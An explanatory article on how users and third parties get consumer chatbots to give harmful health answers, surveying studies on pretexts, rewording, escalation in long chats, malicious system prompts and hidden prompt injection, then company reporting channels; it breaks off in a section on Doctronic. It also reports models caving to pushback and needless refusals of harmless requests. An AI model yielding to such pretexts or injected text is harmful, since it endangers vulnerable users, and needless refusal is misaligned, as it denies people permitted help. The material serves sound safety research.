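# Jailbreaking consumer chatbots for harmful health content, and disputes over whether the failures can be reproduced

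## What counts as jailbreaking a chatbot for harmful health content?

Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in everyday language, many of them about health topics such as symptoms, medicines and diets. The companies use safeguards to prevent or limit harmful output, including training of the underlying model, filters, account settings and alerts to parents. Some users get around these safeguards on purpose, and others do so almost without realizing it. Both are usually called jailbreaking. When researchers, journalists or families publish the dangerous answers, the companies often reply that the test used the wrong product, an old version, the wrong settings or unrealistic prompts. Readers can judge such a reply only if they know how hard the user pushed the chatbot and which safeguards were in place.

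Harmful health content is chatbot output that could injure someone who acts on it. As mild examples, a chatbot helps with self-harm if it encourages a teenager to keep it secret from a parent, and encourages disordered eating if it congratulates a user on skipping lunch again. It helps with drug misuse if it tells a student that a friend's prescription stimulants are fine for exam week, and gives dangerous treatment advice if it tells a patient to replace a blood-pressure tablet with herbal tea. A polished article claiming that sunscreen does more damage than the sun is health disinformation, and it may hurt readers who never used the chatbot.

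An answer can also fail by leaving something out. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers in 2026. Among other things, the group counted how often answers to teenagers in crisis included a hotline number. Leaving out the number matters, but an answer without one may contain nothing harmful, so counting these omissions doesn't measure how many answers were harmful.

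### Jailbreaks and ordinary errors

Many harmful answers involve no jailbreak. In an ordinary error, the user asks sincerely, without trying to trick the chatbot, and gets bad advice. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives a mild example. Someone who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can now drive around the clock. The company conceded that the chatbot might miss the danger, or take the remark as play, and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

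A jailbreak is input that gets a chatbot to produce content its safeguards are meant to block, whether or not the user has any technical skill. Official definitions put more weight on the user's intent. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, uses the word for prompts that "purposely try to circumvent model refusals". A transcript rarely shows intent, but an outsider can check whether the chatbot refuses the plain request but not the altered one.

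Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, built their test on that comparison. They separate the hazard (the kind of harm, such as self-harm) from the attack (the technique that brings it out), so that the same hazard can appear with or without an attack. They sent 264 hazardous prompts to eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, first unaltered and then in jailbroken form. Graders, the people or models that decide whether an answer counts as harmful, marked 11.08% of answers as unsafe when the prompts were unaltered and 18.65% when they were jailbroken, so the rate without an attack was more than half the rate with one.

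Those figures are weak evidence of the rate for health questions in a consumer app. Suicide and self-harm was the only health topic among the eleven hazards, the models were not consumer products, and the automated graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The method is more useful than the figures, because a tester who doesn't also ask the plain version of a question cannot tell whether the jailbreak had any effect.

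Ordinary use means use of the public product, with normal settings, by people who are not testing its safeguards. Unlike ordinary error, it can include jailbreaks. For example, a teenager who talks the chatbot out of a refusal has jailbroken it in ordinary use. A researcher who poses as a teenager is testing the safeguards, so her use is not ordinary even if she types exactly what a real teenager would.

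### Four degrees of effort

Asking a direct question takes the least effort. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the company cannot say that the user worked around its safeguards.

A pretext is a false or unverifiable reason for a request, such as research, fiction or concern for a friend. Adding one takes a single sentence, which a thirteen-year-old can write. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers* describes tests in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable teenagers. When ChatGPT refused, they got the information by saying that it was for a presentation or for a friend.

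A persistent user asks again, rephrases, or simply keeps talking over many turns. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, offers an answer that goes against the safeguards. Someone who talks to a chatbot through a long, bad night can therefore weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

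In a deliberate technical attack, the user changes the form of the request, such as by encoding it or wrapping it in an elaborate template, so that the model's training no longer leads it to refuse. Some companies have become good at stopping these attacks. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every jailbreak the testers tried, but the testers asked about weapons and hacking, not health.

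These degrees can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a fifteen-year-old who has been skipping lunch asks a chatbot how to hide it from her mother. The chatbot declines and suggests that she talk to someone. She replies that it's for a story. She is using the story as a pretext to get past the refusal, so if it works, it is a jailbreak. But she also has an eating problem, and the company built the safeguard to protect users like her. Her claim could even be true, since teenagers do write stories about what is happening to them, and a forty-year-old novelist might send the same words.

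OpenAI's limits for users aged 13 to 17 apply even when the user frames a request as fictional, historical or educational, according to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*. Under that rule, the girl's remark about a story should not change the chatbot's answer. If it does, she has circumvented a safeguard and the safeguard has also failed.

### From message to answer

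Several systems handle a user's message before the user sees a reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this principle defence in depth. Developers combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors because each has limits. ChatGPT is the best-documented example.

The first layer was in place before she typed anything. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and point users towards help. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it added a method called safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method in detail. Each practice answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product, $r = h \cdot s$. The reward is therefore zero for an answer that seriously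 breaks the rules, however useful it is, and low for a curt refusal, which is safe but not very helpful. The model does best by giving the harmless part of what the user wanted or by pointing to something better.

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The signals include the hours at which someone uses ChatGPT, how long the account has been active and the age given at signup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Since August 2026 ChatGPT has automatically put an account into a separate teen mode if it estimates that the user is under 18 or the user states an age from 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities among the areas where that mode applies stronger protections.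 If the system mistakes our fifteen-year-old for an adult, it applies the adult rules to her.

The app also adds a system prompt before her message, a set of standing instructions from the company that she does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, and the company updates it from time to time. The April 2026 update added guidelines on disordered eating, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. A company can thus change how its chatbot handles a health topic without retraining the model, so a test from March may not reflect how the chatbot behaves in May.

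When a user has memory switched on, the chatbot can draw on details from earlier chats, which can help or hurt. For example, if the user said last week that they wanted to die, that is a reason for caution that would be missing from a chat without memory. In 2025, OpenAI said it was researching how to keep responses appropriate across separate conversations.

Software called a router may then choose which model answers. OpenAI said the GPT-5 router picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, and that smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that by October 2025 the company was also sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models it considered better suited to them. Different models can therefore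 answer different parts of the same conversation.

After the model produces an answer, smaller programs called classifiers check it by sorting the text into categories. ChatGPT blocks the answer if they flag it as contrary to the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI admitted that some content had got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

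Parental alerts are the last layer of protection, and they don't change the chatbot's answer. If a parent has linked an account to the teenager's, OpenAI's staff review what the system flags, and the company aims to notify the parent within an hour, a spokeswoman told Engadget. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that in Common Sense Media's tests, the teen mode refused sexual role-play as promised, but the alerts hardly ever arrived. It also reports that OpenAI disputes the method behind this finding.

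Much of this disappears when a tester uses the API, the interface that lets developers reach a model without the consumer app. The model's trained behaviour remains, but the teen mode, age estimate, memory, parental alerts and the app's standing instructions are gone. Anthropic states that updates to its system prompt do not apply to the API. The tester also names a model directly, so no router chooses one, and OpenAI notes that many API queries run without the web browsing that ChatGPT has on by default. Output filters are harder to generalise about, because developers can build their own and companies differ in what they run behind the interface. Developers can also add instructions that may make the model stricter or looser than the app. The missing layers do not always make the API look worse than the product, since a long remembered history can also push an app's answers in the wrong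 direction.

### The same question, different answers

Two people who type the same question may get different replies even when every layer is held constant. A language model generates its reply one fragment at a time rather than looking up a stored answer. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment and picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early pick can affect the rest of the reply, so a reply that happens to open with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with a heading may continue as a list.

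Developers assume in their own tests that a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Yuan and colleagues generated four independent answers to each prompt and graded each one separately. Graders that are themselves models also vary, so *MedRiskEval* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models, averaged ten runs of its automated grader before classifying an answer as a refusal. Wording is another source of variation, and *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found models that reversed their behaviour when a prompt was slightly paraphrased.

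A failure is reproducible if it recurs at a measurable rate when others repeat the test under the stated conditions, even if it does not recur every time. The failure rate is the share of trials in which the output meets a stated definition of harmful. A company that tries a reported prompt once and gets a refusal has therefore not shown that the report was wrong. Readers also cannot tell from one screenshot how often the harmful answer appears.

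### Why refusing more is no cure

A nurse checking a chart might ask which common medicines are dangerous to combine, and so might a parent whose toddler has been in the bathroom cabinet. A person at risk of self-harm may ask the same question in the same words, and the correct answer is the same for all three.

A company might train its model to judge the asker's intent and refuse when the intent looks bad. Yuan and colleagues found this approach brittle. An older OpenAI model, o3, fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a more suspicious-sounding one for the same information. Any pretext exploits that weakness, because it changes the apparent intent without changing the information requested. Safe completion shifts the judgement from the question to the answer, and in the team's experiments it improved safety on prompts with both innocent and harmful uses. However, those experiments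 used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and the subjects listed include crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data but not self-harm or eating disorders. The method works well where a general overview is harmless and only the operational detail is dangerous. But in health, a single fact can account for all of an answer's danger and all of its value. The tests in *OpenSafeIntent* also found some abstract answers that were unsafe.

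There is little evidence that blanket refusal makes a chatbot safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and that these rates had almost no correlation with how often the same models complied with harmful requests ($r = -0.032$). Many of the needless refusals concerned persuasion and politics, so the audit does not give a rate for health. A comparison between models also cannot prove that making one particular model stricter would have no effect. But it does mean that a chatbot's readiness to refuse is a poor guide to how well it withstands misuse. Maple and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system that does nothing, as "vacuously safe".

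Needless refusals of health questions can affect teenagers who are already ill, as well as the parent with the toddler. Engadget reports that in Common Sense Media's tests, messages from one test profile described a stopped period, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging. ChatGPT for Teens recognised the signs of physical danger and advised the supposed teenager to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. A chatbot that refused every message about purging would not have given that advice. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk overall, but said it wants teenagers to get replies like this one.

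## How do users get past health safeguards?

In 2023 a typical jailbreak was an elaborate script that told a chatbot to play a character with no safety rules. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023), a watchdog group, used such scripts in an early study of chatbots and eating disorders. It put the same 20 questions to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI, once plainly and once with a jailbreak. The chatbots gave harmful answers to 23% of the plain questions and 67% of the jailbroken ones.

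The three products responded very differently to jailbreaking. ChatGPT went from 4 harmful answers out of 20 to all 20. My AI refused every plain question but gave harmful answers to 12 of the jailbroken ones, so a test without jailbreaks would have rated it perfectly safe. Bard gave harmful answers to 10 of the 20 questions without a jailbreak and to 8 with one. Each question got only one answer, so a difference of two could easily be chance. Google has since turned Bard into Gemini and the other two products have changed as well, so the figures describe only past versions.

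Later studies found that users can often get past safeguards without a script by giving a false reason for asking, rewording the question, arguing with a refusal, approaching the subject in small steps, or continuing the conversation.

### Changing the reason or the wording

Users can get past a model's judgement of intent by giving a false reason for asking. A pharmacist who doubts a customer's story can ask for a prescription, but a chatbot usually has only the text. If the company trains its model to accept stories that nobody can check, anyone willing to lie can get past the safeguard, but a model trained to reject them will also refuse nurses, writers and worried friends who are telling the truth.

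In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a one-sentence pretext. They used the API to send six general-purpose models the prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drug misuse from the Center's 2025 "Fake Friend" report, with and without a claim about what the answer was for. With the claim, the rate of harmful answers about eating disorders rose from 18% to 34% for GPT-5, from 35% to 80% for DeepSeek V3, and from 38% to 91% for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

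GPT-5.2 was the exception. It gave harmful answers slightly less often with the pretext in all three subjects. But with no pretext, it gave harmful answers to 54% of the eating-disorder prompts, three times GPT-5's rate. A pretext can't add many harmful answers if the model already gives them without one, so a small effect doesn't prove that the safeguard is strong.

Several of the study's authors work for Slingshot AI, whose own mental-health chatbot, Ash, had the lowest overall rate of harmful answers on these prompts. That affiliation is a reason to be careful with the ranking. It matters less when comparing each model's answers with and without the pretext.

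Users can change the form of a refused request without giving a reason for asking. Fiction is a borderline case, because it gives a reason and also changes the form of the answer. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on the public versions of six chatbots over four days in November 2025. The researchers asked for health disinformation on six topics, such as the claim that sunscreen causes cancer. Thirty requests were direct, thirty gave the chatbot a character to play and thirty asked for fiction. Each request went into a new chat with default settings.

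The table gives the share of each set of 30 requests that produced disinformation.

| Chatbot (model) | Direct request | Playing a character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

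Gemini refused all 30 direct requests, so Google's safeguards did cover these topics, but it produced the same kind of false claims almost every time the form changed. Modi and colleagues concluded that its protection depends mainly on how a request is phrased and much less on its content. ChatGPT and Claude withstood all 90 requests, which is good evidence that safeguards can work despite both changes of form, at least for well-known false claims. Grok fits this pattern only partly, because giving it a character to play nearly halved its rate of false claims.

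Safeguards can also get worse. Copilot refused all the direct requests when researchers ran them in 2023, but complied with almost half in 2025.

The reviewers did not count an answer as disinformation if it came with a clear disclaimer. In 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted chatbot answers as harmful even when they carried a warning, and 94% of the harmful answers it found did. Both choices seem reasonable for their subject, because a disclaimer can correct a false claim about sunscreen, but readers can still follow instructions that come with a warning.

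Rewording also gives the user another try. Because chatbot output is partly random, a model that fails on 10% of attempts has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four independent attempts ($1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$). *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes a test that requested medical disinformation in four consecutive rounds. The most resistant model, a reasoning version of GPT-4o accessed through Copilot, refused in 15 of 50 cases and produced disinformation in the other 35. Attempts within one chat are not independent, because the earlier refusal remains in the model's input and the user can argue with it.

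### Wearing down a refusal

A user may push back by insisting, complaining or telling the chatbot that it is letting them down, without giving a new reason or rewording the request.

The likely cause of the failure is that companies train their models to be both helpful and safe, and the two aims conflict when a user objects to a refusal. *When Helpfulness Backfires* offers some support for this. The models it tested went along with illogical requests for medical misinformation even when they knew enough to see that the requests were wrong, which the paper attributes to a tendency to put helpfulness ahead of critical reasoning. Pressure seems to affect conversations with teenagers too. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that pushback from simulated teenagers raised failure rates on the limits for diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

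Gradual escalation gets past safeguards that judge each message alone. A conversation may begin with nutrition homework and drift towards the user's own meals. No single message looks alarming, so a filter that reads only the latest one flags nothing. The model receives the earlier messages too, but Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that developers mostly do safety training on short, single-prompt examples. The model therefore gets little practice at noticing where a series of harmless-looking questions is going.

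In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a simulated user either stated the whole harmful goal in one message or spread it over several, with each new message building on the last answer. The three models tested appeared robust against the single message but complied much more often when the goal was spread out.

In the simulated mental-health conversations of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), concerning chatbot behaviour increased on average from turn to turn, but the individual conversations fell into four groups. Some got worse gradually, some got worse soon after the first turn and stayed that way, some got worse and then recovered, and some barely got worse at all. A tester who grades only the final answer will miss the harm in the conversations that recovered.

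The chatbot may also propose the next step itself, so a user can move well beyond the original question just by replying "yes" each time. When Stamatis and colleagues added their one-sentence pretext, GPT-5 invited a follow-up in 88% of its answers about suicide and self-harm, up from 20% without the pretext.

Safeguards may also weaken in very long conversations. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that this may happen to parts of its safety training, but it gave no figures. Salmani and Lewis have since measured a decline in three smaller open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. They had a second copy of each model play a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal and talk to the first. An automated classifier then labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

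One of the two goals was to get specialised medical advice that should come from a professional. The first answer to that request was safe in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The safe share fell to between 38% and 46% by the sixth answer, and to between 15% and 28% by the fifty-first. Most of the decline came in the first six answers. All three models ended up less safe on the medical request than on the other request, which concerned weapons.

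Salmani and Lewis noticed that the simulated user's messages generally became milder over time, according to the same classifier, while the model's answers kept getting worse. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its answers should have improved. They suspect that the transcript itself causes the decline, because once it contains a few partial concessions, the model continues in the same direction. A chatbot can therefore fail by following the earlier conversation too closely, as well as by ignoring it.

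This explanation is plausible but unproven. A classifier can rate a message as mild even when it requests more of something harmful, and no human reviewers checked the labels. The experiment combined length with constant pressure, so it doesn't show whether a long, friendly chat about nothing in particular would weaken a safeguard. It also didn't test consumer apps such as ChatGPT, which suggests a break during very long sessions, though users can ignore the suggestion.

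### Six chatbots and a change of context

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, combined several of these methods. The two Northeastern University researchers wrote one conversation about self-harm and one about suicide, and tried both on six chatbots. Each conversation opened with a question that made clear that the user intended to hurt themselves. In later messages, the user presented the same request as academic and asked for more and more detail, but never took back the stated intention.

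Pi and the free version of ChatGPT passed both the suicide and self-harm tests, while the paid version of ChatGPT and Perplexity failed both. Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the suicide test, but the researchers marked them as failing the self-harm test.

These failures varied widely in severity. Paid ChatGPT and Perplexity gave specific information tailored to the person described, and a practising doctor helped the researchers confirm that the information could lead to lethal harm. The researchers report that Claude never listed explicit methods or tools and stayed at a high academic level, so it's hard to see why its self-harm result counts as a failure. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they set no threshold for failing. They also report in the introduction that five of the six chatbots failed at least one test, but their results table shows four.

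It's unclear why the free and paid versions of ChatGPT performed differently, since both were labeled GPT-4o. When the researchers reached the free account's usage limit, they continued with ChatGPT's standard model, so part of the free result may come from a different model. Chance may also have played a part, since the study gives only one verdict for each chatbot on each test and no failure rate. The researchers also adjusted the wording slightly for some of the chatbots. The study therefore shows that these failures could happen in 2025, but it's weak evidence about which product was safer.

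Several chatbots in Schoene and Canca's study responded well to the first message but dropped their safeguards after the context changed. The researchers suggest that the model may have failed to retain the user's stated intent, or may have given more weight to the academic framing. They think the first explanation is unlikely because the model retained other parts of the conversation. They argue that once someone discloses an intention to hurt themselves, the chatbot should switch to a protection that is much harder to undo.

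They acknowledge that a user who knows about such a rule can hide their intent from the start and open with the pretext. That would defeat the protection for someone who is planning ahead, but the rule could still help a person in a sudden crisis who types what they feel first and looks for a way around the refusal afterwards. Canca also suggested a waiting period for such information, according to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report.

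According to the same report, the companies altered their models after the researchers notified them, and the chatbots then shut down talk of self-harm when given the study's prompts. In 2026 Stamatis and colleagues ran the two conversations on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and all six gave safe answers nearly 100% of the time.

A model can evidently do almost perfectly on two known conversations and still be easy to get harmful answers from on the same subject. Kimi K2 passed along with the others, but when the same team sent it the Center's prompts on suicide and self-harm, it gave harmful answers to 13% without a pretext and 58% with one. DeepSeek V3's rate rose from 12.5% to 30%. The two tests define harm differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. If a company fixes only its model's responses to the prompts in a report, the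 model will pass when someone repeats that report's tests, but a new pretext may work just as well.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes two changes meant to address the more general problem of context. First, the company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs that appear gradually over a conversation, so an ordinary-looking request can get a more careful answer because of what came before it. Second, it introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger to carry some of that context from one chat to the next. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

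If these changes work, they should help against gradual escalation and against users who start a new chat after a refusal. They also address the failure Schoene and Canca found, where a new framing outweighed the user's stated intention.

All the evidence that the safeguards work comes from OpenAI's internal tests. Within long single conversations, the company reports a 50% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm, and a 16% improvement where the danger was to other people. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others.

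OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after the change, so the percentages are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe answers rose from 20% to 30%, which would leave most answers unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. The company also designed the conversations to be difficult, so even with those rates, readers couldn't tell how often an ordinary user gets an unsafe answer.

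OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could omit something important or make ChatGPT overcautious with someone who is in no danger. In everyday chats, the company found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

OpenAI's work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The company claims no improvement for eating disorders, drug misuse or dangerous treatment advice, so a fifteen-year-old who wants to hide her skipped lunches may get no extra protection. Yet in tests by Stamatis and colleagues, a pretext had a large effect on responses to eating-disorder and drug prompts.

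### Attacks by someone other than the user

Sometimes the user asks a sincere question, but somebody else has tampered with the chatbot. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, a related attack in which an attacker supplies text that the model takes as instructions when it should treat it as data. The attacker may be the user, but the text can also come from a third party through a web page or a piece of software. A third party can also set up a chatbot to be harmful from the start.

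In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious developer. They used the API to give five models hidden instructions to answer health questions incorrectly and in a convincing scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions, twice each. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20.

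This method works because companies train their models to follow developers' system-level instructions. Legitimate businesses need models to do this, for example to keep a pharmacy's chatbot on topic. The researchers were also able to set up a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where ChatGPT users find customised versions of the product, so the danger isn't limited to people who use little-known websites.

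All five models are now old. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation in the 2026 test of consumer chatbots, but that test doesn't show how the five models' successors would do, because the requests came from the user and the companies' own instructions were in place.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated patients with 12 medical problems and had software add hidden text to the patient's message before it reached the model. Some of the added text used the patient's details to make a bad treatment sound suitable. For the most dangerous treatments, the team added invented studies or guidelines. The main test used three lightweight models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and ran each problem three times per model.

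With the hidden text, the models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made one in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. The unsafe advice persisted in 69% of the attacked conversations when the simulated patient followed up later.

The 94.4% success rate covers all 12 problems. For those with extremely high potential harm, Lee and colleagues report 91.7%, but they appear to have swapped this figure with the one for high harm. They list five problems in the extreme group, which makes 45 conversations, and they report 42 successes, or 93.3%, for a group of that size.

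In October 2025 the team tried a refined version of the attack on three stronger models. They tested one case, in which the unsafe answer was to recommend that a pregnant patient take a drug known to cause severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe recommendation in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. None of them did so without the attack. The older Claude 3 Haiku had refused to make this recommendation every time in the main test, though against a weaker attack. Fifteen runs of one case are too few for a reliable rate, and the companies have released newer models since then, but the results do show that a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

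An attacker would need a way into the conversation, such as a malicious browser extension or a compromised plug-in. Lee and colleagues simulated that step and did not break into a real consumer app, so their success rates apply only to attackers who already have access to the conversation. A patient would see their own question and a confident answer, but not the text the attacker had added.

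## How do companies handle reports of harmful answers?

Most people who report a harmful answer know what the chatbot told them but not why, and the company holds the records that might explain it. For example, a patient who gets bad advice because of hidden text can report the answer but not the cause, because they never saw the text.

### Where a report goes

Suppose the fifteen-year-old's mother finds the conversation about skipped lunches and wants to report it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's help pages, she can tap the thumbs-down under the answer on her daughter's phone and choose "Safety or Legal concern". She can also use OpenAI's *Report Content* web form, where she would enter a link, any useful details and, if she thinks the answer is illegal, the law it breaks. Reporting from the message is probably better because it makes clearer which answer she means.

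OpenAI says on its web form that it will confirm that it has received a report and, if it takes action, notify the owner of the content. People can use the same form to report forum posts and customised chatbots. Notifying the owner makes sense for those, because somebody else made them, but it makes little sense for an answer that ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the mother what it decided.

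Reporting an answer can also reduce the user's privacy. The French company Mistral AI says in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* that anyone who files a report gives it the right to access their messages as well as the chatbot's output, to improve its services. A teenager who reports an answer about self-harm therefore also gives the company access to what they typed to get it.

Researchers often report harmful answers to a company's security team. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, such as a bug that exposes other people's data. But the public bounties at four large chatbot companies mostly exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers.

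| Company | Where to report a harmful answer | Does the public bounty pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the app or on a web form | Not for jailbreaks, with case-by-case exceptions for direct harm to users |
| Anthropic | By email | No |
| Google | Through feedback in the app | No |
| Microsoft | On its security portal, as "AI derived harm" | Usually not |

Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts, which the company asks people to report by email with enough detail for staff to replicate them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists a different email address for these reports. Anthropic says it will acknowledge security reports within three business days, but it's unclear whether that covers an email about a harmful answer.

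Google's bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's security managers still want to hear about them, but through the product's feedback button.

Microsoft tells researchers in its *Copilot Bounty Program* to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Modi and colleagues got false health claims from Copilot when it was running on GPT-5, but none from ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1. An outsider can't tell whether the fault in such a case lies in the model, Microsoft's instructions to it or Microsoft's filters, so they may not know which company to contact.

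### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. Its rules exclude jailbreaks, such as one that returns information easily found through a search engine (OpenAI, 2026). Under the same rules, the company may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and it can fix them in specific steps.

This test of importance works badly for health because a reviewer who checks only whether the facts are online would miss how a chatbot tailors them to the user. Many of the worst dieting tips are easy to find online, but a search engine doesn't adapt them to one girl's meals and then offer to plan the rest of her week. The paid version of ChatGPT failed Schoene and Canca's tests partly because it tailored information in this way.

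OpenAI also requires that some reported flaws be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This rule applies only to attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, a program that acts on the user's behalf. If a company applied the same threshold to health answers, it would reject reports of a failure that occurred in one conversation out of three, even though that rate is far too high for a product that teenagers use.

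Companies have reasonable grounds for not paying for reports of single jailbreaks. Fixing a bug that leaks data stops the leak, but training a model to refuse one reported prompt may not stop other versions of that prompt from working. Testers could also submit endless rewordings and ask for a reward each time. These reasons don't excuse companies from replying to the reports.

Companies pay well for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts, if they expose dangerous biological information. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for one, and OpenAI has raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Both programmes are private, and Anthropic's participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A participant who found a technique that also worked on questions about self-harm would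 need Anthropic's permission to warn the public.

### Twenty reports from one account

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's web form for reporting harmful answers. The researchers created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They chose the web form because OpenAI directs users to it in its article on the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. They kept the default settings, except that they opted out of having the conversations used to train OpenAI's models.

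On 16 September they held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot was reluctant, they sometimes claimed the answer was for a presentation. The next day they reported the 20 answers they considered most harmful, submitting a separate form for each under the matching category. They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks.

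OpenAI sent one email, a week after receiving 20 reports about two conversations. The email didn't identify the report it was answering, address the harmful content or explain what would happen next. CCDH counts the other 19 reports as unanswered. OpenAI may have treated all 20 as a single case, but a real 13-year-old would have had no way of knowing that.

The test is good evidence that someone could make a serious report through this form and learn almost nothing from the company. All the reports came from one account on one day, so the test can't show how often users in general get a response. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a promise, because the company may have adopted its current wording about confirming receipt after the test.

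CCDH also couldn't see what OpenAI did with the reports. Staff may have read all 20 and used them to improve the model, or nobody may have looked at any of them. Sending the same prompts again a month later wouldn't have shown whether the reports had any effect, because better answers could have come from other changes. By October, for example, OpenAI was already sending sensitive parts of conversations to different models.

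### Doctronic and the wrong chatbot

Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, runs a medical chatbot that anyone can use. It also supplies an AI system that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot program. The state runs the pilot in a regulatory sandbox, where it temporarily waives certain rules so that a company can test a product under supervision.

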